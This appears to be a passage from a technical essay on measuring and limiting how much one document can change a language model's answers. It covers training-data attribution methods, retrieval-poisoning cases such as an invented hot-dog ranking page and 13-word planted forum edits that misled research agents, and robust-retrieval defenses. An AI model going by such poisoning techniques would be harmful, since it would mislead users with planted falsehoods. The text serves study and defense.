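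The remaining assumption can fail even for a learner as simple as the one-weight learner from the discussion of breakdown points, whose answer is $k/(k + \lambda n)$ when $k$ pages support it. If $\lambda n$ is 0.1, a single page moves the answer most of the way from 0 to 1, to about 0.91.

| Pages that support the answer | Answer | Estimated drop from removing one | Actual drop from removing one | Actual drop from removing all |
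|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.99 |

When only one page supports the answer, the formula underestimates that page's effect by a factor of 11. It divides the page's pull by the curvature with the page included, which is 1.1, but the correct divisor is the curvature without the page, which is 0.1. So the estimate can be least reliable for single-source facts, where one document matters most.

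### Two identical pages

If two identical pages support the answer, removing either one lowers the model's confidence in it by only 0.04, because the other still supports it. Removing both lowers it by 0.95. Better estimates of each page's leave-one-out effect wouldn't reveal this joint effect, because the true leave-one-out effects are small. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) also gives a related reason not to treat leave-one-out effects as a gold standard, which is that removing a training example identical to the test case may barely change the prediction.

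*Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) found that a text had less influence on a trained model's predictions of that same text if it had near-duplicates than if it was unique. Yet the model reproduced texts with near-duplicates much more closely, with an average overlap score of 0.363 compared with 0.070 for unique texts. The study also suggests that copies can be spotted by comparing the two training examples that most influence a text. The first had 9.1 times as much influence as the second, on average, for unique texts, but only 1.3 times as much for texts with near-duplicates.

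Adding up individual effects can also overestimate their combined effect. Starting with no pages, adding either copy alone would raise the answer by 0.91, for a sum of 1.82, but adding both raises it by only 0.95. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) corrects such sums with a term for each pair of examples. Across six combinations of data and model, its estimates tracked the results of retraining without a group much better than those of earlier influence methods.

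### Comparing gradients

A cheaper approach skips the Hessian. One training update on document $d$ with step size $\alpha$ changes the error on a question $q$ by about

$$-\alpha\, \nabla \ell_q^{\top} \nabla \ell_d,$$

so a document whose gradient points the same way as the question's gradient should help the model answer it. The simplest method, Grad-Dot, computes this product once for the finished model. TracIn adds up such products along the training run. TRAK and EK-FAC bring back an approximate Hessian.

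Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested whether these methods can find the documents that taught a model a fact. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, and asked about each fact in a format that no training document had used. With one document per fact, TRAK ranked the right document first about 90 percent of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, TRAK's top 50 included fewer than 10 percent of the right documents. The corresponding figures for EK-FAC were 70 and 45 percent. When the team added decoys that copied the format of the questions but concerned other functions, TRAK found almost none of the right documents.

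An ordinary keyword search did well throughout, which makes sense because the test measures how well a method finds documents that state a fact, whether or not removing one of them would change the model's answer. With 50 documents per fact, removing one would probably change very little.

Yu and colleagues traced many of the failures to tokens that the model had learned well. If the model gives a token probability $p$, the token's usual gradient contains a factor of $1 - p$, so the gradient nearly vanishes once the model is confident. As a result, the words that taught the fact count for less than the filler around them. Removing this factor and scoring each document by only its ten strongest tokens raised Grad-Dot's success in one test from 1 to 100 percent. Across several methods and data sets, the two changes together added 35 to 72 percentage points.

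### Differentiating through the whole training run

MAGIC, the method that Ilyas and Engstrom introduced, avoids approximating the Hessian by computing the slope exactly for one particular training run. It fixes the starting weights, the order of the data and every other source of randomness, so that the output depends only on the documents' importances. Then it works backward:

1. It computes how the output depends on the final weights.
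2. It goes back one update and computes how the output depends on the importance of each document in that batch, and on the weights before the update.
3. It repeats this until it reaches the start of training, then adds up each document's contributions.

To test the method, Ilyas and Engstrom repeatedly removed a random 1 percent of the training data, retrained the model each time, and compared the predicted and actual errors on test examples. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For the 2-billion-weight model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The predicted errors were also close in size to the actual errors.

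These results are excellent, but random removals rarely test how a method handles copies. If a page has one copy, a random 1 percent of the data will include both the page and its copy only about once in 10,000 draws, so a method could score 0.97 without handling copies correctly. Accuracy also falls as more data is removed, because the method is still a linear approximation. In a later test on CIFAR-10, MAGIC scored 0.91 for removals of 1 percent and 0.78 for removals of 5 percent.

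MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in importance don't cause large changes in the slope. Some standard training recipes aren't smooth. One workaround is to treat the model after a few hundred updates as the starting point, but then the estimates leave out whatever the model learned before that.

Each backward pass takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and it handles only one output. A belief is an average over a set of questions, so one pass can estimate every document's effect on one belief in one run. Checking thousands of beliefs would take thousands of passes.

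In September 2026, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, published a cheaper version. A single backward pass can measure a weighted combination of many outputs, so they chose a few informative combinations and reconstructed the rest. They tested it on 500 outputs with 50 passes, a tenth of what MAGIC needs, plus an extra forward computation for each pass. The scores below are rank correlations after random removals of 1 percent:

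| Model | 50 passes | 100 passes | MAGIC, 500 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 10 million weights | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Language model, 92 million weights | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.995 |

These figures are for SPELL, the variant designed to predict removals. It beat the other low-compute methods at these budgets, but at 50 passes its accuracy was less than half of MAGIC's. The language model's score covers only fine-tuning on 2,048 passages from children's stories.

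*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) uses higher derivatives to replace the straight line with a curve. Gunn proves that the method can predict the effect of removing a few documents to any desired accuracy if the higher-order terms shrink fast enough. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as much storage. In a test on a tiny model trained on names, Gunn removed the 18 names containing an "x" and predicted the model's error on the name "max". The straight-line estimate was poor, and the higher-order ones were better.

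Nobody has tested whether large models meet Gunn's condition, but the one-weight learner with a single page does not. The first ten terms give a predicted drop of 0.56, still well short of the true 0.91.

### Effects smaller than the noise

MAGIC fixes the randomness, so it estimates a document's effect in one run. The same document may have a different effect in a run with a different data order. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of two images. Standard methods gave one image a high influence score when the network processed it early and a much lower score when it came later.

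Averaging over many training runs reduces the noise, but *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains why this quickly requires too much computation. Halving the uncertainty about one document's effect takes four times as many runs, and covering the whole data set multiplies that by the number of documents. Scores can also vary because a method uses random shortcuts, such as random gradient compression. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* notes that researchers commonly average several sets of scores to reduce this second kind of noise. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) recommends using attribution only when the expected noise is low.

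An average can also hide a document that does nothing in most runs and a lot of damage in a few.

Panda and colleagues define a document's influence by how easily someone could tell training runs that included it from runs that left it out. They express this as a shift of $\mu$ standard deviations, the scale also used in differential privacy accounting. A privacy guarantee limits $\mu$ for every possible document and data set, whereas their $\mu$ describes a document already in the data. They estimated $\mu$ from a single run and used it to find planted fine-tuning examples that steered Llama 3.1 8B's opinions.

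### Advocates' edits to Wikipedia

*Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) applied MAGIC to real text that people had written to promote a cause. The Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a volunteer group, had added sourced material about animal welfare to 115 Wikipedia pages. The researchers combined 118 of these edits with 118 random passages from other Wikipedia articles and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on the 236 documents, using five different training orders.

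In every training order, the ten documents with the most influence on 80 animal-welfare questions were all advocates' edits. For 90 other questions about the same companies and politicians, four to six of the top ten were advocates' edits, about as many as chance would produce. The ranking within the top ten for the animal-welfare questions changed with the training order. The edits that most consistently appeared in that top ten described specific commitments with dates, such as a supermarket's promise to sell only cage-free eggs by 2027.

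The result is consistent, but the comparison was easy because the random passages weren't about animal welfare. Almost any text on the subject might have outranked them. The researchers, who disclose affiliations with animal-welfare research organizations, suggest a future test against animal-welfare text by other writers.

The scores also measure how well the model predicts text, not what it would tell a user. In a separate check, fine-tuning on the edits lowered the model's perplexity on animal-welfare text from 11.9 to 8.4. The paper's abstract calls this text held out, but the methods section describes testing on the same two sets used for training. If the methods section is right, memorization could explain much of the drop.

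A follow-up suggests the method has trouble with finer distinctions. Brazilek and Dunn first tried MAGIC on pairs of passages that shared a topic but differed in one stylistic feature. The apparent effects shrank toward zero as they added data, and the largest ones changed sign. They also found that some differences in perplexity almost disappeared once the passages used the same vocabulary, so the models had mostly learned words rather than attitudes. An honest page and a planted page about the same mill would be similarly closely matched.

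Fine-tuning experiments like this one can show that a kind of text changes a model's predictions, and on which subjects, but not how large the change would be in pretraining. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck argue that the effect would be only two to five times weaker in a frontier model, partly because developers give Wikipedia extra weight. But their calculation compares the sizes of two pretraining sets, whereas they measured the effect in a fine-tuning set of 236 documents.

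Each of those documents was 0.4 percent of the data. A 1,000-token edit that a model processed nine times in 15 trillion tokens of pretraining would make up a share about seven million times smaller. Its effect need not be seven million times weaker, because the number of documents on the same subject may matter more than the size of the corpus. The effect would also depend on how much survives the rest of training. Brazilek and Dunn say that the size of such effects in pretraining is an open question, and that no attribution method on an academic budget addresses it directly.

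### The few records that reverse a conclusion

Groups of documents matter more than single ones when copies or related pages support the same claim. Economists have studied the similar problem of how few observations someone would have to remove from a study to reverse its conclusion. Trying every group is impractical because there are over a billion ways to remove 4 observations from 400, and testing them at one second each would take more than 33 years.

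Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, estimate each observation's influence, remove the observations that contribute most to the conclusion, and repeat the analysis once. The observed change is a guaranteed lower bound on the largest change that removing that many observations can cause. In a Mexican trial of small loans, removing a single observation out of about 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated effect on household profit. Other findings held after 5 or even 10 percent of the data was removed.

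This fragility arises when an effect is small compared with the variation in the data. It can occur without outliers or a faulty model, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove it. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found another example in Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by having people vote between pairs of answers. Removing two votes, or 0.003 percent of the total, changed which model came first.

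In terms of the threshold breakdown point, a successful removal gives an upper limit on the number of changes needed, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, showed that adding up individual influences can miss fragile results even in regressions with one explanatory variable, because one outlier can hide another. The only method that passed all their tests removes the most influential observation, reruns the analysis and repeats. With two identical pages, removing one raises the other's leave-one-out effect from 0.04 to 0.91, so this method would find the pair once it had removed either page.

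Refitting a regression takes little compute, but each round for a language model requires another training run. A developer could still do it once for an important belief by removing the 20 documents with the highest influence estimates and retraining. If the belief collapsed by much more than the variation between runs, it probably depended on those 20 documents or fewer.

### Can attribution enforce a limit?

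Attribution is useful for deciding which documents people should review. A developer could estimate which documents most affect a model's answer about a drug dose, have a pharmacist check the top hundred, remove any that are wrong and retrain. Retraining is also needed to check the estimates, because *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that influence estimates for language models can correspond only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution's contribution to pretraining is explanation, since knowing why a document mattered can help developers choose what to train on next.

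An automatic limit based on these measurements doesn't work, even if they are perfect. Suppose a program measures every page's leave-one-out effect exactly, deletes each page whose effect exceeds 0.1, and retrains. If one page supports the one-weight learner's answer, the program deletes it and the answer becomes 0. If two pages do, each has an effect of 0.04, so the program keeps both and the answer is 0.95. Adding the second page therefore moves the answer by 0.95, slightly more than the 0.91 that the first page would have moved it without the program, so the one-document sensitivity has not fallen. The program would also delete an honest page if it were the only source for a fact, and would keep a lie that somebody posted twice.

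The program could measure the effect of groups of pages instead, but ten independent pages that support a well-known fact also have a large combined effect. The program would need more than influence scores to distinguish them from copies.

Deleting influential pages also doesn't protect against documents nobody has written yet, such as the page in the bridge example that repeats "1851" a thousand times. Broderick and colleagues similarly distinguish their measure, which concerns removing data an analyst already has, from gross-error sensitivity, which concerns arbitrary contamination.

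Researchers can use the influence formula to search for a hypothetical document that would do a lot of damage. If retraining confirms the damage, they have a lower bound on the one-document sensitivity, but the search can't prove that no worse document exists. Attackers can search the same way. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* describes an earlier attack, Infusion, that uses influence functions to choose and alter training examples. Infusion worked reliably only on image models, and its effects on language models faded with longer training.

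Results can also depend on the method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could try several methods and report only the result that supports their claim. A publisher seeking payment and a developer denying responsibility would have opposite reasons to do this, so any rule based on influence scores would have to specify the method in advance.

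A real limit has to act during training. A program could compare each document's gradient with the gradients for a fixed list of questions and shrink any update that would change an answer too much. That would roughly limit the immediate effect on those questions, but later updates could still amplify that effect, and an adversary could target a question that isn't on the list. Private gradient descent avoids both problems by clipping every document's gradient and adding noise.

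*Tunable Sensitivity to Large Errors in Neural Network Training* (Keren, Sabato and Schuller, 2016) changes the gradient by adding a setting that controls how strongly training responds to examples the network predicts badly. The goal was more accurate networks, and the paper proves no limit on any example's influence. Deeper networks tended to do best with more sensitivity to such examples, so turning the setting down for safety could reduce accuracy. It would also weaken the effect of new facts along with that of new lies, as a cap does in the example of the two mills.

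## Documents the model retrieves when it answers

A retrieved document doesn't go through training, so limits on training don't restrict its effect. It also competes with far fewer documents. A pretraining set holds billions, but a search program gives the model only a handful, often three to thirty. On an obscure question, only one of them may contain an answer, and its author can then largely determine what the system tells its users.

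### One invented page

In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published a page on a personal website titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". The page ranked Germain first, with 7.5 hot dogs eaten at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, an event that doesn't exist. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*, Germain says Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it, either because it was more discerning or because it was slower to find the page.

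Almost nobody else had written about the subject, so no other pages competed with this one. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later published a similar page about a contest in Paris, with Notopoulos as the winner, but the AI answer still named Germain. Germain attributes this to several other pages that had repeated the first claim by then, including a BBC article that called it false.

When Gizmodo checked, Google and ChatGPT had stopped presenting the claim as fact, but this was after Germain had publicized the trick. Google still treated another of Germain's invented pages, about traffic officers who excel at hula-hooping, as true during the Scientific American interview.

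### Thirteen words on a shared page

An attacker can also add a sentence to a page that search engines already rank highly. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) measured how well this works on deep-research agents, which turn a question into many web searches and write a report from the results. They put 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants in Austin and canceling an internet contract, to three open-source agents (Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink). Between 17 and 23 percent of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites such as Reddit and YouTube, where users post the content. The same few pages came up repeatedly for different questions on a topic, so an attacker wouldn't have to guess anyone's exact question.

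For each topic, the team took the user-written page that appeared most often and added about 13 words promoting something that doesn't exist. They edited the search results before the agent received them and did not change the live web. The agents retrieved the altered page in 57 to 76 percent of runs, and 38 to 51 percent of the reports from those runs mentioned the invented name. Across all runs, 22 to 37 percent of reports mentioned it. No report mentioned it when the agent had not retrieved the altered page.

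Changing one document raised the probability of a chosen output by 22 to 37 percentage points on average. For comparison, the estimated limit for one sequence in VaultGemma's pretraining data is 1.9 points. But the two figures measure different things, and adding an invented restaurant to a list of real ones is probably easier than replacing a true date with a false one.

The 13 words had an advantage because the agents saw only a search snippet of about 25 words from each page. In another test, the agents received whole Reddit threads, with about 130 words added at the end of up to three threads per topic. The additions made up at most 4 percent of the retrieved text, but 30 to 53 percent of the reports from runs that retrieved them mentioned the invented name.

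The recommendation's plausibility mattered more. STORM passed on the 13-word recommendation for an invented roadside-assistance service every time it retrieved the text, but never did so for an invented cryptocurrency. On 460 questions about medical supplements, Co-STORM recommended a nonexistent compound in 10 percent of its reports.

All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and stronger models may be less likely to accept false text. Zhang and colleagues did not attack commercial agents, because that would have meant publishing false text on the live web, but they did count those agents' citations. User-written sites supplied 12.1 percent of the citations from Gemini Deep Research and 0.4 percent of those from OpenAI Deep Research, so a single forum post is probably more likely to reach a reader through some products than others.

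### How much does one passage in three matter?

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) controlled how many of the retrieved passages were false. A compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B answered factual questions from three passages, and a program altered some of them by swapping a name, changing a number or inserting a negation. The second column below covers only questions the model had answered correctly from the original passages, while the last two columns cover all runs.

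| Passages altered | Correct answers lost | Answers that declined to commit | Answers that repeated a false detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 31% | 0% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 35% | 11% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 46% | 24% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 63% | 15% |

When one of three passages was false, the model lost over a third of its correct answers. In many of those cases it refused to answer, and it repeated the planted detail much less often. A single false passage may therefore lower a model's belief in the true answer more than it raises its belief in any particular false one.

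The study used only 37 distinct questions, so the figure for one altered passage could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 48 percent. The rows also cover different mixes of questions, because the program could alter all three passages only when each contained something it was able to change.

The prompt instructed the model to answer only from the passages. With three true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. With no passages and permission to use what it had learned in training, it got 84 percent right. The false passages therefore didn't have to override that training. The same would be true without the instruction if a question were so obscure that the model hadn't learned the answer, but Fasolino tested only well-known subjects.

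Results are more mixed for stronger models under a neutral prompt. *RAGSTRESS* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) gave five models 700 multiple-choice exam questions with up to five retrieved documents each. With accurate documents, every model got at least 98 percent right. When the search could return only documents stating a wrong answer, Claude Opus 4.6 fell to about 75 percent and Qwen3-32B to about 30 percent. Qwen was less resistant to false documents even though it had scored slightly higher than Opus without any documents, 83 percent to 79.

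When the search could return both accurate and altered documents, Opus got 95 percent right and Qwen 82 percent, although about 79 percent of the retrieved documents were altered. Half of the kinds of alteration did not assert a wrong answer, so the test was milder than the 79 percent figure suggests. Still, the better models often seem able to pick out the truth when at least one document states it. Yang and colleagues did not test the effect of a single false document among accurate ones.

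### Answering again without a passage

For retrieved passages, a developer can measure the leave-one-out effect directly instead of estimating it from gradients. The system answers once with all the passages, then again with each passage removed in turn. With 10 passages, this takes 11 answers and no retraining.

When Fasolino ran identical prompts twice, the answers matched word for word in only 88.4 percent of cases, so a change in wording after removing a passage is weak evidence that the passage mattered. The two answers differed in correctness in only one of 147 pairs. It's therefore better to compare what the answers assert, or the token probabilities if the system provides them.

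When two retrieved passages make the same claim, removing only one may not change the answer, just as with identical training documents. But a developer can more practically test the removal of groups of passages than groups of training documents. Ten passages form 45 pairs, and testing every subset takes 1,024 answers, which is too many for everyday use but feasible when auditing an important answer.

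The developer also has to decide whether to leave the removed passage's place empty or let the next search result move up. Leaving it empty measures what the passage contributed to this input. Letting the next result move up comes closer to what would have happened if the page had never existed. With a deep-research agent, removing a page can also change the later searches, so the developer has to repeat the whole run. The agent's searches also vary from run to run even when no page is removed.

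Leave-one-out tests would be useful for warning users. If removing one page makes an answer disappear, the system can tell the user that the answer depends on a single source, here a reporter's personal website. It would have to give the same warning about an honestly written page that is the only source for a mill's opening year. As with training documents, the tests don't limit how much a page written later could change an answer.

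### Reading each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, a method for getting a limit that covers future pages. The model answers the question from each retrieved passage, or each small group of passages, without seeing the rest. A false passage can then affect only one of the answers, just as a planted training document can affect only one shard's model.

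Combining the answers is harder than counting votes between fixed options, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG offers two ways to do it:

- **Keywords.** A program extracts the keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each one and discards those with low counts. The model then writes a final answer from the surviving keywords, without the passages.
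- **Token probabilities.** For each token of the reply, the model computes a separate set of probabilities from each passage. The program combines them and chooses the next token from the result.

The first method counts a keyword only once per answer, so repeating "1851" a thousand times doesn't give a page more influence. The second method lets each passage contribute a probability of at most 1 to any token.

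In a simplified version of the keyword method, the system reads ten passages one at a time and keeps any keyword that appears in at least $t$ answers. An attacker who gets $m$ false passages into the list pushes out $m$ honest ones. This changes $m$ answers, so no keyword's count can rise or fall by more than $m$. A certificate can therefore guarantee that a keyword will survive if its count is at least $t + m$, and that it will not appear in the final prompt if its count is below $t - m$.

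Suppose $t$ is 3, seven answers contain 1850 as the year a bridge opened, one contains 1851 and two contain no year. One false passage could lower the count for 1850 to six and raise that for 1851 to two, so 1850 would still be the only year in the final prompt. Two false passages could raise the count for 1851 to three, and the prompt might then contain both years. Certifying an answer against two false passages therefore requires checking what the model would answer from each combination of keywords the attacker could produce.

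The vote-margin proof also applies when token probabilities are summed instead of votes, so a lead of 5.7 in summed probability is safe against two false passages. Averaging the probabilities from ten passages keeps any one passage from moving a belief by more than 10 percentage points. Splitting the training data ten ways gives the same limit, but averaging over passages requires only one trained model.

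On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71 percent correctly without an attack and would provably stay correct under attack on 38 percent. Ordinary retrieval answered 69 percent correctly without an attack but had no such guarantee for any question. Most of the tests allowed one false passage among ten, and the models were Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, all several generations old.

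RobustRAG also cut the success rate of actual attacks from over 90 percent to about 10 percent. One of these attacks, PoisonedRAG, plants passages written to match a particular question and support a chosen wrong answer.

Xiang and colleagues point out that no method of this kind can work unless useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones, because otherwise even a person couldn't find the truth from the passages alone. A question with only one honest source no longer meets this condition once an attacker adds one page. Even without an attack, a threshold of three would discard the honest page's answer, because the other nine passages don't mention the subject. Lowering the threshold to one would keep that answer, but would also accept a false answer from a single malicious page.

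A guarantee about passages is also weaker than one about documents. Search programs often split long pages into passages and retrieve them separately, so one page could supply several of the ten passages. A developer can fix this by accepting only one passage from each page or by putting all of a page's passages in the same reading.

### Choosing passages that agree

Reading every passage separately takes time. In one comparison, RobustRAG took about 26 seconds per question. Two newer methods instead select some of the passages and have the model answer once.

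*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 possible sets of three. It converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and represents each set by joining its three embeddings. It then looks for the most central set, the one with more than half of all the sets within the smallest distance of it. The model receives a weighted average of that set's embeddings as its context. The process took about 6 seconds per question.

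The guarantee requires most sets to contain no false passage. If $\varepsilon$ of $K$ passages are false and each set holds $n$, the condition is

$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}.$$

One false passage among eight leaves 35 of the 56 sets clean, or 62.5 percent. Two leave only 20, or 35.7 percent, so the guarantee fails even though honest passages still outnumber false ones by six to two. The size of the sets makes a big difference to the share that stays clean:

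| Passages per set | 1 false of 8 | 2 false of 8 | 3 false of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 75% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 75% | 53.6% | 35.7% |
| 3 | 62.5% | 35.7% | 17.9% |
| 4 | 50% | 21.4% | 7.1% |

Smaller sets tolerate more false passages but give the model less evidence to combine. Retrieving more passages also increases the number of false ones that can be tolerated. With sets of three, the condition allows two false passages if the search returns at least 11 passages.

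Even when the condition holds, the theorem is weak. It limits the angle by which false passages can turn the selected embedding, but not whether the answer changes. In the main tests under attack, the average limit ranged from about 48 to 134 degrees. Two embeddings at 90 degrees have a similarity score of zero, so a limit near or above that rules out very little. To conclude that the selected set is clean, Tan and colleagues must also assume that sets with a false passage lie well apart from clean ones. That assumption may not hold when a forged page copies an honest page and changes only the year.

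The test results are much better than the theorem suggests. With one PoisonedRAG passage among eight, PRA-RAG cut the attack's success rate from 18–48 percent to 0–3 percent across two models and three sets of questions. Accuracy without an attack fell by 1 to 14 points. In another experiment, four of 20 passages were false, which leaves fewer than half of the sets clean, so the guarantee no longer applied. The attack still succeeded at most 3 percent of the time. But the tests used existing attacks with default settings, and an attacker who knew about PRA-RAG might do better.

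*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) looks for outliers among the retrieved passages. It adds each passage to the question, runs the text through a separate small model and records how the passage shifts that model's internal state. It then subtracts the average shift to remove what the passages have in common because they cover the same topic. Next it finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the adjusted shifts, and scores each passage by how far it is from that point and from its nearest neighbors. The main model reads only the passages that deviate least, at most half of the total.

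The theorem guarantees that the filter blocks every false passage if fewer than half of the passages are false, the honest ones produce similar shifts, and every false one differs enough from every honest one. Checking the last two conditions requires knowing which passages are false, so a developer can't use the theorem to certify the answer to a particular question.

In tests with one PoisonedRAG passage among ten, the RAGSentinel filter reduced the attack's success rate from 38 to 3 percent for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a standard question set. It also reduced accuracy without an attack from 78 to 71 percent. The filter got worse as the number of false passages grew. With Mistral-7B and four false passages among ten, the attack succeeded more often than the model answered correctly, even though most of the passages were still genuine. The filter's performance therefore depends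 on how separate the genuine and false passages are, as well as on how many are false.

Quan and colleagues also tested their filter against attacks designed to defeat it. These attacks raised the success rate on another question set, HotpotQA, to as much as 11 percent. The attackers knew how the filter worked but could not query the small model it used. The filter could also remove an honest page that corrects a widespread error, because such a page might look like an outlier.

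### Crowded results, combined evidence and trusted sources

All three methods depend on how many passages are false, so an attacker can defeat them by filling the search results with false ones. Xiang and colleagues reply that a search engine makes it hard to capture most of the top positions. This is a good reply for popular questions, but on an obscure subject such as a village mill, a few new pages could outnumber everything else written about it. A developer can limit each website to one passage, which forces the attacker to use more websites. Coordinated sources remain a problem, as they are in training, but investigating who owns ten websites is easier than investigating every website in a pretraining set.

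Separate reading also works poorly for questions whose answer depends on several passages. To say which of two mills opened first, a model may need one page about each. Even if it answered once from each of the 56 sets of three passages, only six sets would contain both pages, so the evidence alone could not give the correct answer a majority.

Test results are mixed on whether RobustRAG loses more accuracy on questions that require combining facts from different pages, as most HotpotQA questions do. In tests by Quan and colleagues without an attack, RobustRAG answered 55 to 57 percent of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 71 to 76 percent for ordinary retrieval. That is a loss of 16 to 21 points, compared with 6 to 11 points on Natural Questions. In tests by Tan and colleagues, however, RobustRAG with Vicuna-7B lost more on Natural Questions than on HotpotQA, and with Mistral-7B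 it gained slightly on both.

A system could instead split such a question into parts, look up each mill's opening year separately and compare the two results. If both years are certified against two false passages, two false passages can't change the comparison. But the system has to choose the parts without reading the retrieved passages, or a false passage could influence the choice. Each part also needs several honest sources.

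Giving more weight to reliable sources would reduce the number of honest passages that a system needs. The crudest way to do this is to block whole sites. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight user-written sites, Co-STORM used 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and an automatic quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They warn that such scores may not reflect the value of first-hand accounts. Blocking those sites would not have stopped Germain, whose page was on a personal website.

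Zhang and colleagues tried to screen out planted text with filters that look for unnatural wording, but the planted text was more fluent than real users' posts, so the filters would have removed the real posts first. A developer therefore has to base each document's weight on something an attacker can't fake, such as the web address from which the search program fetched the document.

Suppose each page from a county archive counts for five votes and each anonymous page for one. Four anonymous pages can't outvote the archive's record of when a mill opened, even if that record is the only accurate source. But one forged record in the archive could also outvote four accurate anonymous pages.

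## What limits on influence cost in rare facts

Voting, private training and separate reading of passages all fail to recover the village mill's opening year, because only one page gives it. A better algorithm wouldn't help, since the failure follows from the guarantees themselves.

### Why a guaranteed answer can't depend on one page

Suppose a system's answer is certified not to change if up to $k$ documents are removed, and at most $k$ documents state that answer. Then the system would have given the same answer without any of those documents. The answer may still be right, because other documents imply it or because the system guessed well.

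Suppose 200 versions of the training data are identical except that each gives a different year on the only page about the mill. Deleting that page makes all the versions the same. If the system's answer in every version is certified not to change when any one page is removed, the answer must be the same in all 200 versions, so it can be right in only one of them.

A limit on how far beliefs can move allows a little more. Let $b_0(y)$ be the belief in year $y$ without the page, and $b_y(y)$ the belief in year $y$ when the page gives that year. If no page can move a belief by more than $s$, then

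$$\frac{1}{200}\sum_{y} b_y(y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{200}\sum_{y}\big(b_0(y) + s\big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{200} + s,$$

because the beliefs without the page add up to at most 1. Under differential privacy the page can multiply each belief by up to $e^{\epsilon}$, so the average is at most $e^{\epsilon}/200 + \delta$. Feldman proved a bound of this form for classifiers. The last row of the table is for comparison.

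| Guarantee | Highest average belief in the mill's true year |
|---|---|
| Certificate against one removal | 0.5% |
| Differential privacy, $\epsilon = 2$ | 3.7% |
| Average of 20 models trained on separate shards | 5.5% |
| No document moves a belief by more than 10 points | 10.5% |
| None: a Bayesian reader of a publisher with 5% random errors | 95% |

Choosing the most common answer doesn't solve the problem. Only one of the 20 shards contains the page, so if the other 19 models abstain, the true year wins by one vote to none, which is too small a lead for any certificate. If the other models guess at random instead, more than half the time at least two will give the same wrong year and outvote the model trained on the page.

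If the page fills two sequences, or appears twice, the privacy limit at $\epsilon = 2$ rises to 27 percent. If it fills three sequences, or appears three times, the basic group rule gives no limit, and even a more careful calculation gives a limit of 90 percent.

The limit restricts learning of precise facts the most. At $\epsilon = 2$, one page could raise the average belief in the mill's true century from 50 to 93 percent, but in its decade only from 5 to 37 percent and in its year from 0.5 to 3.7 percent. If 5 percent of a publisher's pages give a random year, a Bayesian reader would multiply the odds by a likelihood ratio of 3,801 for the year and only 39 for the century, because a random error often lands in the right century. The privacy guarantee lets the page multiply the odds by about 8 for the year and 14 for the century.

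A certificate that covers only additions can protect a single-source fact. For example, if a system always answered from the earliest page on a question, no number of later pages could change its answer about the mill. But a liar who published first would get the same protection, even against an honest correction, and the system would need publication dates that nobody can forge. A limit that applies to every possible data set can't exempt the honest page, because that page was itself an addition to a data set without it.

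### How much depends on rare examples

Losing the opening year of one mill hardly matters, but losing every fact of that kind might. Feldman's long-tail theory estimates the loss for classifiers. It treats the data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as photos of one bird species from one angle. A few are common and a great many are rare, and the learner can't label a subpopulation reliably until it has seen an example. On average,

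$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times (\text{one-off examples the learner gets wrong}),$$

where a one-off example is the only one of its kind in the data, and $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once.

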